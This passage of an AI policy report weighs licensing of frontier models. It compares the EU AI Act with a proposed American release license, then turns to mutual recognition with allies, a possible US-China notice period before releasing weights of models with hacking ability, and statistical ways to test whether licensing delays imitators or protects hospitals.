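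| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Only in the EU, by restricting or withdrawing the model | Full duties apply to models with systemic risk |
| American release license, as proposed in *Certified Safe* | Training above a compute threshold, or unusual risk | Yes, before release | One decision, with no effective recall |

### Agreements with allies and with China

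A developer that needed separate approval in Washington, London and Brussels might have to run the same tests three times. Rasser wants an American review agency to work toward mutual recognition with allies, in which each country accepts some of the others' work. Countries have long done this in aviation. Since 2011, an agreement has let American and European regulators rely on much of each other's certification. But after the 737 MAX crashes, the European regulator did its own review before letting the airplane fly again.

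Countries can recognize one another's test results or one another's licensing decisions. Suppose two agencies each catch 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly stop 10 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If either can refuse a license, they catch 96 percent of dangerous models but wrongly stop 19 percent of harmless ones. If each accepts the other's approval, only one reviews the model, and developers will apply to the more lenient agency. Sharing results while keeping separate decisions saves work without giving developers that choice. The joint test of Kimi K3 was this kind of cooperation. Sharing results would be harder with the classified tests that the president's June order requires.

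Mutual recognition would not include China, so licensing by the allies alone would still leave a gap. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents, though the agreement does not require anyone to test or withhold a model. But the Chinese ministry's stated fear of attacks on critical infrastructure is close to the American fear of Heron. In July, President Xi Jinping called for open-source development but also for "security and controllability", and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against focusing only on the call for open-source development.

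A modest agreement could require developers in both countries to give notice and wait perhaps three months before publishing the parameters of any model above an agreed level of hacking ability. Each government could test the other country's models through the developers' public services, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Neither government could easily verify what the other's military or intelligence services did with unpublished models, so the agreement would mainly protect both countries from criminals.

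### Evidence on whether a national license works

Rasser argues that every unpredictable pause in access to American models risks pushing customers toward Chinese ones. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June 2026. Most of that period came before the 12 June order, and lower prices could explain much of the fall. AISI's narrower gap also dates from before the controls could have affected it.

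Researchers could measure how long open models take to match each leading American model, before and after a licensing law. If these times have a standard deviation of about two months, researchers would need seven models from each period for an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-month change, and more than 60 from each for the same chance of detecting a one-month change. A law that delayed American releases by three months would have slowed imitators if the open equivalents also came three months later, but would only have shortened the American lead if they arrived on their old schedule.

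To find out whether development had moved abroad, an agency could ask companies and cloud providers where they carried out large training runs. It could also compare developers just above the licensing threshold with those just below it. If only those above the threshold had moved, that would be good evidence that licensing was the cause, whereas a move by both groups might reflect cheaper electricity or more available chips.

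Safety is harder to measure, but hospital records would help. Officials could compare 100 hospitals that receive repairs found with Heron during the review with 100 similar hospitals that do not. If the first group suffers clearly fewer successful attacks after the open equivalent appears, the license gave defenders useful time. If both groups suffer equally, officials should check how many hospitals installed the repairs before concluding that the delay was useless.
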